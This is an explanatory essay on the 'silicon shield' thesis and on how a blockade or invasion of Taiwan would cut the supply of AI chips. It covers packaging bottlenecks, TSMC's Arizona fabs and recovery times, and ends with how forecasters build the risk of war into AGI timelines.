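# A Taiwan conflict as a shock to AI computing power, and the silicon shield thesis

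## Addison's argument that chips protect Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims and has refused to rule out taking by force. Its factories make most of the advanced chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. Does that industry make a Chinese attack less likely, and how would an attack affect AI?

"Compute" means the computing power available to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, processors that work by the thousand in data centres. Most firms that design these chips do not make them. Nvidia, the best-known designer, sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips for other firms and has no products of its own. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Lin Hong-wen, a journalist who has covered the industry since 1993, explains in ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip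 War* that the process takes around 1,500 steps and that a modern fab costs at least $10 billion. The most advanced fabs also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to high-speed memory in a finished AI chip. About 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind AI needs, come from Taiwan, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

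### The article of September 2000

The idea that the chip industry protects Taiwan is older than the AI boom. *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, by the journalist Craig Addison (2000) in the International Herald Tribune, argued that the industry shielded Taiwan whether or not the United States built a missile shield for East Asia.

During the 1990s Taiwan became the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. Addison argued that a Chinese attack would cut off much of that supply. IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco all relied on Taiwanese companies for parts and manufacturing, so a strike on a factory in Taiwan would harm them too. Addison expected the disruption to reduce the market value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe by trillions of dollars.

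This could deter an attack only if China's leaders knew it. Addison conceded that Chinese officers might not realise what destroying a single fab would do to the world's computer supply. But he thought President Jiang Zemin must, because Jiang had trained as an engineer and served as minister of electronics, and his son was a partner in a fab project in Shanghai. Addison concluded that China would have to "think long and hard" before it attacked.

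The United States had never promised to fight for Taiwan, but Addison judged that its dependence on Taiwanese hardware made intervention "highly probable" if China attacked. He cited the events of 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison read this as a warning against disrupting Taiwan's exports as well as against invading. He also argued that the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991 fought less for Kuwait than for Kuwait's oil. Any defence of Taiwan would need Japanese support, and Addison expected Japan's own reliance on Taiwanese manufacturers to count heavily in its decision.

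### Restraint and rescue

The article describes two ways chips could protect Taiwan, and people who argue about the silicon shield often switch between them. The first is restraint, in which China holds back because an attack would do it too much harm. The second is rescue, in which countries that depend on Taiwan come to its defence.

In Addison's version, the losses fall on American, Japanese and European companies, and he says nothing about losses to China. By his argument, Beijing in 2000 would have held back mostly because other countries might rescue Taiwan or retaliate in some other way. In the more recent version, as Asia Times describes it, China holds back because its own economy depends on Taiwanese chips, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

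Restraint works only if several things are true:

- an attack would really stop the supply;
- China would bear a large part of the loss, directly or through retaliation;
- China's leaders foresee this;
- they mind the loss more than they value taking Taiwan.

Countries that depend on Taiwan's chips would come to its rescue only if they had no other supplier they could turn to in time. Their governments must also think losing the supply would be worse than fighting China, and Beijing must believe that they think so. The war would also have to preserve the chip supply. The comparison with Kuwait obscures this condition, because an army can retake an oilfield and pump from it again, but a fab is much more fragile. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable", as the Taipei Times reported. If Liu was right, an American intervention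 might punish China without restoring any chip shipments.

### Computers, then chips

Addison was writing about Taiwan's electronics industry as a whole more than its chips, and not about AI chips. Jeremy Chiang, a Taiwanese researcher who read the original manuscript of Addison's book, says in USIP's *'Silicon Shield'* podcast that its subject was Taiwan as the "Republic of Computers", an island that mattered for its large share of electronics manufacturing rather than for any technological lead. By the early 2000s, brands such as Dell, Apple and HP bought between 95% and 100% of their notebook computers from Taiwanese manufacturers. By Lin's account in ChinaTalk, TSMC was only beginning to show signs of technological leadership at the time. TSMC's progress since then helps Addison's case in one respect, because rivals can learn to assemble notebooks far more easily than to make the most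 advanced processors.

The book, *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*, came out in 2001. In a preview for the Taipei Times that May, Addison gave chips a larger role in his argument. More than 300 American "fabless" chipmakers, which design chips but own no factories to make them, bought over half their wafers from Taiwanese foundries. He also explained how this dependence could lead the United States to war. Michael Dell and Cisco's chief executive John Chambers, both supporters of President George W. Bush, would press Bush to protect their suppliers. Addison now called American intervention "certain". His new evidence was a recent remark by Bush that the US military would protect Taiwan, which falls well short of making intervention certain.

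Addison's 2009 documentary, *Silicon Shield: Two Chinas, One World*, shifted his argument towards mutual dependence between Taiwan and China. It borrowed a phrase from Intel's Andy Grove, "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", and suggested that the shield had kept the missile crisis of 1995–96 from growing into a war. A Taipei Times reviewer pointed out that two of Addison's interviewees undercut this claim. Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president during the crisis, said that China had never intended to attack. William Perry, then US defense secretary, said that the shield raised the stakes but was not an absolute deterrent. The film interviewed no Chinese decision-makers, so it could not test whether the shield had deterred China. In 2022 Addison released an updated version, *Silicon Shield 2025*, with new statistics but little new argument. He has made no known public statement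 on how AI affects his thesis.

### What a war would cost

If the economic cost of a war is what deters it, the size of that cost matters. In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output, more than the cost of either the Covid-19 pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09. Bloomberg also estimated the cost of a year-long blockade without a war.

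| Fall in GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |

These numbers rest on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the war lasts a year, though Bloomberg's analysts think a few months more plausible. Trade between the United States and China stops completely, and American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods. The world loses Taiwan's output, which Bloomberg puts at 62% of cutting-edge logic chips (a lower share than the Stimson Center's, which comes from 2024 capacity data), and China halts its own chip exports. Factories that use chips cut production in proportion to the shortage, though stockpiles could reduce the loss. Other assumptions lower the estimate, because the model keeps the fighting inside the Asia-Pacific, rules out nuclear weapons and leaves out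 the loss of Chinese critical minerals. If every chip-dependent industry stopped, the global loss would exceed 15%.

Bloomberg estimates that China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States, so Addison's argument for Chinese restraint no longer has to depend on other countries' losses. But the war estimate combines the effects of the chip shortage with those of severed trade and blocked shipping, many of which would occur even if Taiwan had no fabs. The blockade estimate is a better measure of the losses from the chip shortage, because Bloomberg attributes most of the blockade's damage to chips. Even so, the analysts say Beijing probably still considers an all-out attack too risky because American forces might defeat it.

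### Objections and replies

Many critics say China wants Taiwan for political reasons that outweigh any supply of chips. Chien-Huei Wu, a supply chain researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, says in Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* that China would invade out of nationalism, not for TSMC. Liu, who had called TSMC a deterrent in 2022, said a year later, "China will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors." Defense Priorities, an American think tank, also thinks Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it sees unification slipping away.

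The political scientist Jared McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that this confuses wanting Taiwan with deciding to invade it. He argues that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded because the costs exceeded the benefits, and that chips are now one of the factors in that comparison. As evidence that some influential people in China think this way, he cites Chen Wenling, a Chinese economist who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC. His reply shows that chips can affect Beijing's decision if the costs and benefits are close, but it doesn't show that they will be.

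Heavy trade with Europe did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and Russia then found other buyers for its energy. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, report from their own study that the volume of trade matters less for deterrence than whether it runs through chokepoints, meaning inputs that one supplier controls and nobody can replace. On their account, a self-sufficient TSMC would invite invasion because China could capture it and run it, but TSMC is less worth capturing because it needs ASML's machines, American design software and Japanese chemicals. Defense Priorities agrees that captured fabs would be of little use to China, but still calls the shield weak. Both views can be right, because making the fabs useless to an invader removes one reason to invade without giving China a reason to refrain.

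Critics of the rescue argument say that Washington's interest in Taiwan has little to do with chips. The journalist Julien Oeuillet, writing in the Taipei Times, traces American efforts to keep the island out of Communist hands to 1945, decades before TSMC existed, and attributes them to its location. This makes the shield less necessary but rescue no less likely. A more damaging criticism is that chips would not justify a war, however much Washington cared about them. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that guarding TSMC's plants cannot be a rationale for fighting a nuclear power. Bloomberg's figures partly support this, since the American economy loses about twice as much in the war as in the blockade. Defenders of rescue can answer that a threat which works never has to be carried out. But it works only if Beijing believes it, and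 Beijing has less reason to believe it if war looks like a bad choice for Washington.

Finally, dependence can fade on both sides. TSMC's planned investment in the United States reached $265 billion in July 2026, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026), and many Taiwanese fear that each new American fab weakens the case for defending the island. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues instead that Taiwan's leverage lies in its engineers' skills, wherever the fabs are, and that the United States has more to lose from a disruption when Taiwanese production is part of its own economy. That argument is plausible while the American plants still depend on Taiwan, but less so if they stop depending on it.

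There is no comparable reply for China's side. US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools already keep TSMC's best products from Chinese buyers and push China to develop substitutes. McKinney concludes that the more Washington withholds in peacetime, the less China has to lose in a war. In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris (2024) count China's separation from the global chip supply, together with the move of production to the United States, among four trends that make an invasion more likely. They put the chance of an invasion within ten years towards the upper end of 51–80%. In a survey they cite, only 10% of specialists thought one probable in that period.

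### The "broken nest"

To strengthen restraint, McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery, above all the EUV machines, if China invaded. Carrying out the threat was meant to hurt both sides. China would know in advance that if it invaded, it might capture no working fabs and would lose the chips it was buying.

The proposal was unpopular. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would already have done damage on that scale. Others thought the threat was unnecessary because the fabs could not run for long without ASML's parts and support. McKinney thinks relying on that would come close to inviting China to seize the fabs. Chinese engineers have already done more than most people expected with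 an older generation of lithography machines, and given enough years they might get captured fabs working well enough.

McKinney's 2024 reassessment found the idea coming back in a milder form. Bloomberg had reported that May that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely, and Taiwan's technology minister hinted that this could be done over the internet. McKinney prefers a remote shut-off to explosives because it could disable all the machines almost at once, with less risk of an accident, and because the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more believable. His main worry is that China, before landing, could cut the fifteen undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet, and that the satellite service Taiwan was acquiring as a backup is comparatively easy to jam. He claims only a marginal gain in deterrence that is hard to measure.

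The proposal also gives the United States less reason to defend Taiwan. If Taiwan disables its fabs as soon as China invades, the United States will have no chip supply left to protect and will need another reason to intervene. The threat also applies only to an invasion. China could blockade Taiwan without entering a fab, and Taiwan would gain nothing by disabling its fabs in response.

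## How a blockade or invasion would cut the supply of AI chips

A conflict over Taiwan would reduce the supply of new AI chips, but most existing ones would keep running because they are in data centres elsewhere. How much supply would fall depends on which production steps happen in Taiwan, and on whether China inspects the island's trade, blocks it or invades.

### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip has three main inputs, according to the *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. The third input is CoWoS, TSMC's method of advanced packaging.

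TSMC, including its plant in Arizona, made about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) placed nearly all packaging in Taiwan too. Memory depends on Taiwan much less, since two of the three main producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. But AI companies can't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until it is packaged with a logic die, so if Taiwan's packaging plants closed, memory would pile up in South Korea.

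Packaging is also where AI has the least spare capacity. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, chipmakers elsewhere could in principle protect AI by making fewer phone and laptop processors, but they could not free up packaging the same way because AI already uses almost all of it. TSMC is adding packaging capacity in Taiwan. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* describes three more plants at a site in the south of the island where two already operate.

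Fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment. If wafer production stopped and everything else carried on, shipments would therefore continue for about four months, but if exports stopped, shipments would end at once. The finished chips go into servers and then into data centres, a disproportionate number of which are in the United States.

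### Quarantine

In a quarantine, China would take control of Taiwan's trade without declaring a blockade, by sending its coast guard or customs officers to inspect traffic. In *Defending Taiwan*, Eyck Freymann (2026) argues that this kind of pressure is a more likely and more dangerous route to a crisis than an invasion. He expects private companies to comply with China's rules voluntarily, and thinks a quarantine might cause little disruption at first. Washington would then have two bad options. It could let Taiwan fall under China's control with its fabs intact, or it could respond and set off the economic crisis itself.

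AI companies, then, might still receive chips, because the fabs would keep their power, staff and materials. But Beijing could decide which shipments left the island, and could hold up those bound for one company or country. It could also lift the restriction whenever it liked, and deliveries would resume quickly because the fabs would be undamaged.

The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* imagines China using military exercises to try to gain control of TSMC. The exercises disrupt traffic around Taiwan, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. The heads of a Chinese state chip fund and of SMIC, China's largest foundry, then offer to buy 51% of the company. Beijing will protect the island's air and sea traffic if TSMC and Taipei accept, but the exercises may continue for weeks or months if they refuse. The scenario is fictional, and a real Taiwanese government would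 have strong reasons to refuse. Still, a purchase would give China working fabs, which it would be unlikely to get by invading.

### Blockade

A full blockade would stop ships and aircraft from entering or leaving Taiwan, so exports of finished chips would end on the first day. Nvidia and AMD hold some inventory and could keep supplying customers for a short time if enough of it was outside Taiwan. Google and Amazon probably have less, because they make chips mainly for their own data centres and install them as they arrive.

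Production inside Taiwan could continue until fuel or materials ran short. Taiwan gets around 30–40% of its electricity from natural gas, which must be shipped in as a liquid. TSMC used about 8% of the island's electricity in 2024. Epoch AI's analyst suspects that the government would ration other businesses' power before cutting off the fabs. That would keep the fabs running for longer, but they still couldn't export their chips.

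The Iran war of 2026 was a milder test of how fabs cope with shortages. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February, most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. This disrupted 20% of the world's supply of liquefied gas and about a third of its helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

In April, Epoch AI judged that even a long closure was unlikely to interrupt AI chip production, because chipmaking is so profitable. TSMC's electricity cost roughly $3 billion in 2024, under 3% of its revenue. Epoch estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs, and thought chipmakers could outbid most other users of helium. TSMC's later results fit this forecast. Its revenue rose 12% in the second quarter, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings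 Call* (2026), and another 16% in the third.

The war in Iran made gas and helium scarce but left the sea routes to Taiwan open. TSMC could pay more, and Taiwan's government said that a major gas exporter had assured it of supplies. Neither would help under a blockade, because the fuel could not get through at any price. The war is therefore good evidence that fabs can survive expensive energy, but weak evidence that they could survive a blockade.

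The shortage would last at least as long as the blockade. If the fabs were still working when it ended, they could ship their stored chips immediately. If wafer production had stopped, customers would wait at least four more months for new chips. Freymann notes that a long blockade might strain China's economy, which gives Beijing some reason to end it.

### Invasion

An invasion would stop exports just as quickly, but they might not resume after the fighting ended. Missiles or shelling could destroy the fabs, and even undamaged fabs might produce nothing.

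Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, describe how easily someone could disable a fab without blowing it up. Photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's circuit pattern, become worthless after small changes to the chemicals that go into them. Dirt on the mirrors of an EUV machine would cripple it. The "broken nest" proposal would make disabling the fabs government policy, but Yadav and Reason point out that individual engineers might do it whatever the government decided.

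The fabs also need people. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, far too many to evacuate in a war. Evacuating a small group with rare knowledge might be enough to stop China from running the most advanced production lines. But it would also hurt Taiwan if Taiwan won, since some of those engineers might never return. The machines also depend on foreign suppliers, who might refuse to serve a fab under occupation.

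### Why existing compute survives

A conflict would disrupt the yearly supply of new chips rather than the installed stock already at work in data centres. American data centres would still have power, because the United States produces more gas than it uses, and the Iran war left its gas prices stable.

As an illustration, suppose the world has 100 units of compute and that this stock would normally grow 2.5-fold each year, adding 150 units in the first year and 375 in the second. Now suppose a war cuts the first year's new supply by 90%, to 15 units, and production stays at 15 units in the second year.

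| Installed stock | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| 90% of new supply lost, no recovery | 100 | 115 | 130 |

The stock of computing power would still grow slightly, but after two years it would be only about a fifth of what it would have been without the war. Such a sudden, large fall in the supply of new compute is a compute shock. AI companies would keep the computing power they had when the war began, but would have to cancel or delay any plan that relied on much more.

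The example leaves out chips that fail or wear out, and counting them would make the result worse. It also assumes that production of AI chips falls by the same share as production of other chips. AI companies might lose less if they outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers and found someone to package them.

### What could replace Taiwan

TSMC's plants in Arizona are the most important alternative. The table shows their status in December 2026, based mostly on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Process names such as N4 and N3 refer to generations of chipmaking technology, and lower numbers are newer.

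| Plant in Arizona | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Installing equipment; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December; no production date |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and related methods | Early construction; due by 2029 |

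The first fab already matters for AI, because Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use processes of the same generation as N4. The fab is also making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, and in an emergency TSMC could switch some of that capacity to AI chips. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 need a 3-nanometre process, which Arizona will not offer until 2027.

Packaging is the weak point, because at the end of 2025 wafers made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for assembly and testing (TrendForce, 2025). TSMC has since signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand packaging capacity in Arizona (Chen, 2026), but TSMC's own packaging plant there is not due until 2029 (TrendForce, 2025). If Taiwan's packaging plants closed in 2027, Arizona could make logic dies for AI chips but would have few places to package them.

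Most of TSMC's new capacity will still be in Taiwan. The company plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on its October 2026 earnings call. One of the plants abroad, in Japan, should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to hold around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once the company finishes every fab it has announced, but several have no completion date.

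Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC, but they could not simply switch their capacity to AI chips. If TSMC makes about 90% of advanced wafers, all its competitors together make only about 10%, which is close to the share that AI chips used in 2025. But these fabs already have customers, and a company would have to adapt its TSMC design to Samsung's process and test the result. The chips would also still need packaging.

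### How long recovery would take

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates. One is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and the other is that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. A rival could match TSMC's technology but lack the factories to match its output. The 15-year estimate is for output of all kinds of processors. It includes time to build new factories, make their tools and recover the engineering knowledge lost with Taiwan.

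TSMC's own schedules suggest that output would take more than 20 months to recover. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that developing a new technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Copying an existing process is faster but still takes years. TSMC chose Arizona in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It finished the building for its second fab there in 2025 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, so fitting out a completed building takes roughly two years, even with the company's Taiwanese engineers available to help.

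However, 15 years looks too long for AI chips. They need a small share of the world's advanced wafers, their buyers can pay more than almost anyone else, and some of the replacement plants are already under construction. If the plants in Arizona and Japan open on schedule, AI chip production could regain part of its old volume within three to five years of an invasion. This guess depends on the plants being able to operate without engineers and suppliers in Taiwan, which they have never had to do.

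### Whether the United States or China would lose more

American companies would lose more chips in absolute terms than Chinese companies, since the four largest designers of AI chips are all American and rely on TSMC. But the United States might still keep its lead in compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and that in a war Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would also start with a larger stock of installed chips.

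China would have an advantage because its own fabs would probably keep running. A war would disrupt their supplies, but stopping production would be hard without bombing them, and according to the post, they would have a good chance of surviving if the conflict was not mainly about AI. Their chips are less competitive than TSMC's. Around 2023, Yadav and Reason estimated that training an advanced model on older chips might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much, but a government could decide to pay that.

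The balance of computing power between the United States and China would depend heavily on how long the disruption lasted. In the first year or two neither country could add much compute, so the larger American stock of chips would matter most. After that the advantage would shift towards whichever country expanded production faster. American expansion depends heavily on whether Arizona can both make and package chips, and Chinese expansion on how quickly China's fabs can improve without foreign tools. Attacks on fabs outside Taiwan could disrupt either country's expansion. If China disabled the American plants with cyberattacks, the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones, leaving both countries with the chips they already had.

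A conflict would not necessarily deprive both sides of Taiwan's production, although the discussion so far assumes it would. China could use a quarantine or blockade to demand looser export controls, or access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, in return for letting trade resume. An American government that did not think advanced AI was close might accept such a deal, and China could then end the crisis with more compute than it had before.

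## How forecasters put a Taiwan war into AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it generally means AI that matches people across most mental work. A war over Taiwan would push the date back only if the war started before AGI arrived and AI companies still needed the chips it cut off. Some forecasters estimate the probability of war separately and multiply it into their forecast. Others treat war as a result of the AI race, and many leave it out.

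### War as one of ten conditions

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave war an explicit probability. They wrote the paper for a forecasting contest about "transformative AGI", meaning AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions for reaching it by 2043, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones held, and multiplied the ten probabilities to get 0.4%.

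One condition in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's AGI forecast was that war would not delay AGI past 2042. Assuming the world was on a path to AGI, they put the chance of a severe war by that year at 40%, and the chance that such a war would cause the delay at 75%. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war delays AGI past 2042, so they multiplied their forecast by 0.7.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 40% estimate on other people's forecasts. In July 2021 six superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median forecast of 14% for a conflict between China and Taiwan that killed at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding such a conflict for fifteen years is 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance of conflict. In May 2023 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion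 by 2035 at 40%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought these figures agreed fairly well, although an invasion and a clash with 100 deaths are different events.

A third source implied a higher risk. In three yearly polls, about 8% of international relations experts predicted that China would use force against Taiwan within a year. If 8% were the yearly risk, the chance of an attack over fifteen years would be 71%. But the share of experts who predict a war is not the probability of one, so the 71% figure deserves little weight. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards roughly 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They settled on 40% for any severe war, because they expected progress towards AGI to alarm rival governments and make war more likely.

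The 75% figure depends on timing, because the forecasters thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years before then, when even a short delay could push it past 2043.

Removing the war factor raises the paper's forecast only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. The factor would matter far more to an optimistic forecaster, cutting a 70% forecast to 49%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected production to shift from TSMC to Samsung and Intel, but only over several years. The objection that these companies could replace TSMC therefore doesn't defeat their argument, which depends only on a delay of that length.

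Another objection is that war could speed up AI by bringing in military money. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of a war shortening timelines at 18%. One commenter there reasoned that a war would probably be too short for the extra research to outweigh the chip shortage. More money also can't quickly replace lost chip production, and the military might take some of the remaining chips for other uses. Military spending would help most if AI companies already had enough compute and lacked something else, such as staff or electricity.

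The essay is more than three years old, and some of its other premises look outdated. It gave a 60% chance that anyone would invent the necessary algorithms by 2043, and a 40% chance that AI would then learn new tasks faster than people do. By April 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, thinks the true figure for the industry is closer to two. Faster coding makes both of the essay's estimates look too low, though it doesn't prove that researchers will soon find the remaining algorithms. The premises about cheap robots and running costs are harder to judge, because most current forecasts cover only mental work.

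The war estimate depends most on the premise that AGI would come late. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment odds substantially. Many forecasters now expect it that soon, so the 0.7 is too pessimistic for them even if the 40% was right in 2023.

### War as a result of the AI race

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes AI development year by year. In its version of 2026, China is falling behind because it lacks compute. It sends all the new AI chips it can make, or smuggle from Taiwan, to one site with about 10% of the world's AI computing power. In 2027 China steals the leading American company's model.

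*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that in the AI 2027 scenario, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has so much more compute. The summary of AI 2027 mentions neither option, but it predicts that the race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender" by the country that is behind.

If the AI race causes the war, forecasts of war and of AI progress can't be made separately, because faster progress makes war more likely. War also tends to come late in this story, when the leading country already has very capable AI and most of the chips it needs. A forecaster who accepts the story therefore has little reason to lengthen an AI timeline to account for a Taiwan war. But a scenario follows only one path and gives no probability that China attacks earlier for some other reason.

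In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario, which provides a partial test of it. The group judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the predicted speed. But the part called "China Wakes Up", in which Beijing brings its AI companies together and makes compute a priority, did not seem to have happened. That response, which was supposed to lead to a crisis over Taiwan, may only be late. Still, the review weakens the assumption that Beijing will be thinking mainly about AI when it decides what to do about Taiwan.

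*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* shows how much depends on that assumption. It keeps most of AI 2027's technical predictions but changes the politics. In its scenario, a trade war escalates, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. The invasion date was wrong, but this order of events is possible and would affect AI timelines much more than a war at the end of the race.

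### War for reasons unrelated to AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post from the first half of 2026, makes the general case for treating war as an outside event, because China might attack for political and military reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. When many forecasters expected an AI takeoff around 2027, they could reasonably ignore this possibility because there was so little time for a war to start first. The post argues that forecasters who expect the takeoff in the 2030s can no longer ignore it.

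According to the post, forecasters who leave war out should say so, and should estimate how likely such a shock is if the chance is significant. The post criticises the AI Futures Project's forecasts for not mentioning a conflict. It also cites a scenario in which China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

Kokotajlo objected in the comments that his timelines were shorter than the post suggested. The author changed the text to say that only some of the group's forecasters had medians in the 2030s, and conceded that anyone confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

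Forecasts have since moved in Kokotajlo's direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's next update, in mid-2026, shortened its timelines slightly further.

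The mid-2026 update still doesn't include a war. The forecasters had not previously agreed on whether to allow for government action that slowed AI down, but they now forecast what happens if AI progresses "as fast as is technically feasible". Taken literally, this condition excludes a Taiwan war and every other slowdown, although the update never mentions Taiwan. The change meets half of the post's request, because readers now know that the dates are not all-things-considered predictions, but they still have to estimate the effect of a war themselves.

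The group's model now simulates the leading company's training run, partly to estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the compute available for AI. A forecaster could use it to model a compute shock from a Taiwan conflict in much the same way.

### How much war changes a forecast

The adjustment is simple if three probabilities are known. Suppose there is a 15% chance that war comes first. Suppose also that the chance of AGI by some date is 70% without a war and 30% with one. The overall forecast is:

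(0.15 × 0.30) + (0.85 × 0.70) = 0.045 + 0.595 = 0.64

Allowing for war lowers the forecast from 70% to 64%. The six-point drop is the chance of war multiplied by how much war would reduce the chance of AGI by the forecast date, or 0.15 × (0.70 − 0.30). Even a frightening war can therefore have a modest effect on a forecast if it is unlikely, or if AGI might still arrive by then.

The chance that war comes before advanced AI depends on how long advanced AI takes to arrive. The superforecasters' 14% over five years is about 3% a year. When the post appeared, the play-money prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion higher, at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, or roughly 10% a year. The post's author thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

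The table shows the effect of each rate if the forecast is still 70% without a war and 30% with one.

| Years until the forecast date | Chance of war by then, at 3% a year | Fall in the forecast | Chance of war by then, at 10% a year | Fall in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 2 points | 19% | 8 points |
| 5 | 14% | 6 points | 41% | 16 points |
| 10 | 26% | 11 points | 65% | 26 points |
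| 15 | 37% | 15 points | 79% | 32 points |

These falls are slightly too large, because some of the wars would start after AGI had arrived. But they show why a forecaster in 2023 who expected AGI around 2040 had to take war more seriously than one who now expects it in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo is in the second group. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that his median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away.

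Another of the group's forecasters gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, about three years from now. If a war would halve that chance, the risk of an invasion lowers the forecast to about 57% at the 3% rate and 52% at the 10% rate. The result depends more on which rate is used than on any detail of the calculation, and nobody has a reliable way to choose the rate.

These odds cover an invasion or a deadly conflict, but not a bloodless blockade. No invasion had occurred by early December 2026, so some of the risk included in Manifold's earlier odds has passed. If that risk was spread evenly over time, those odds imply a chance of about 29% between now and 2030. Metaculus forecasts from May 2023 gave a blockade a 35% chance by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 29% and 40% for an invasion. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* also considers a blockade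 significantly more likely than a full invasion.

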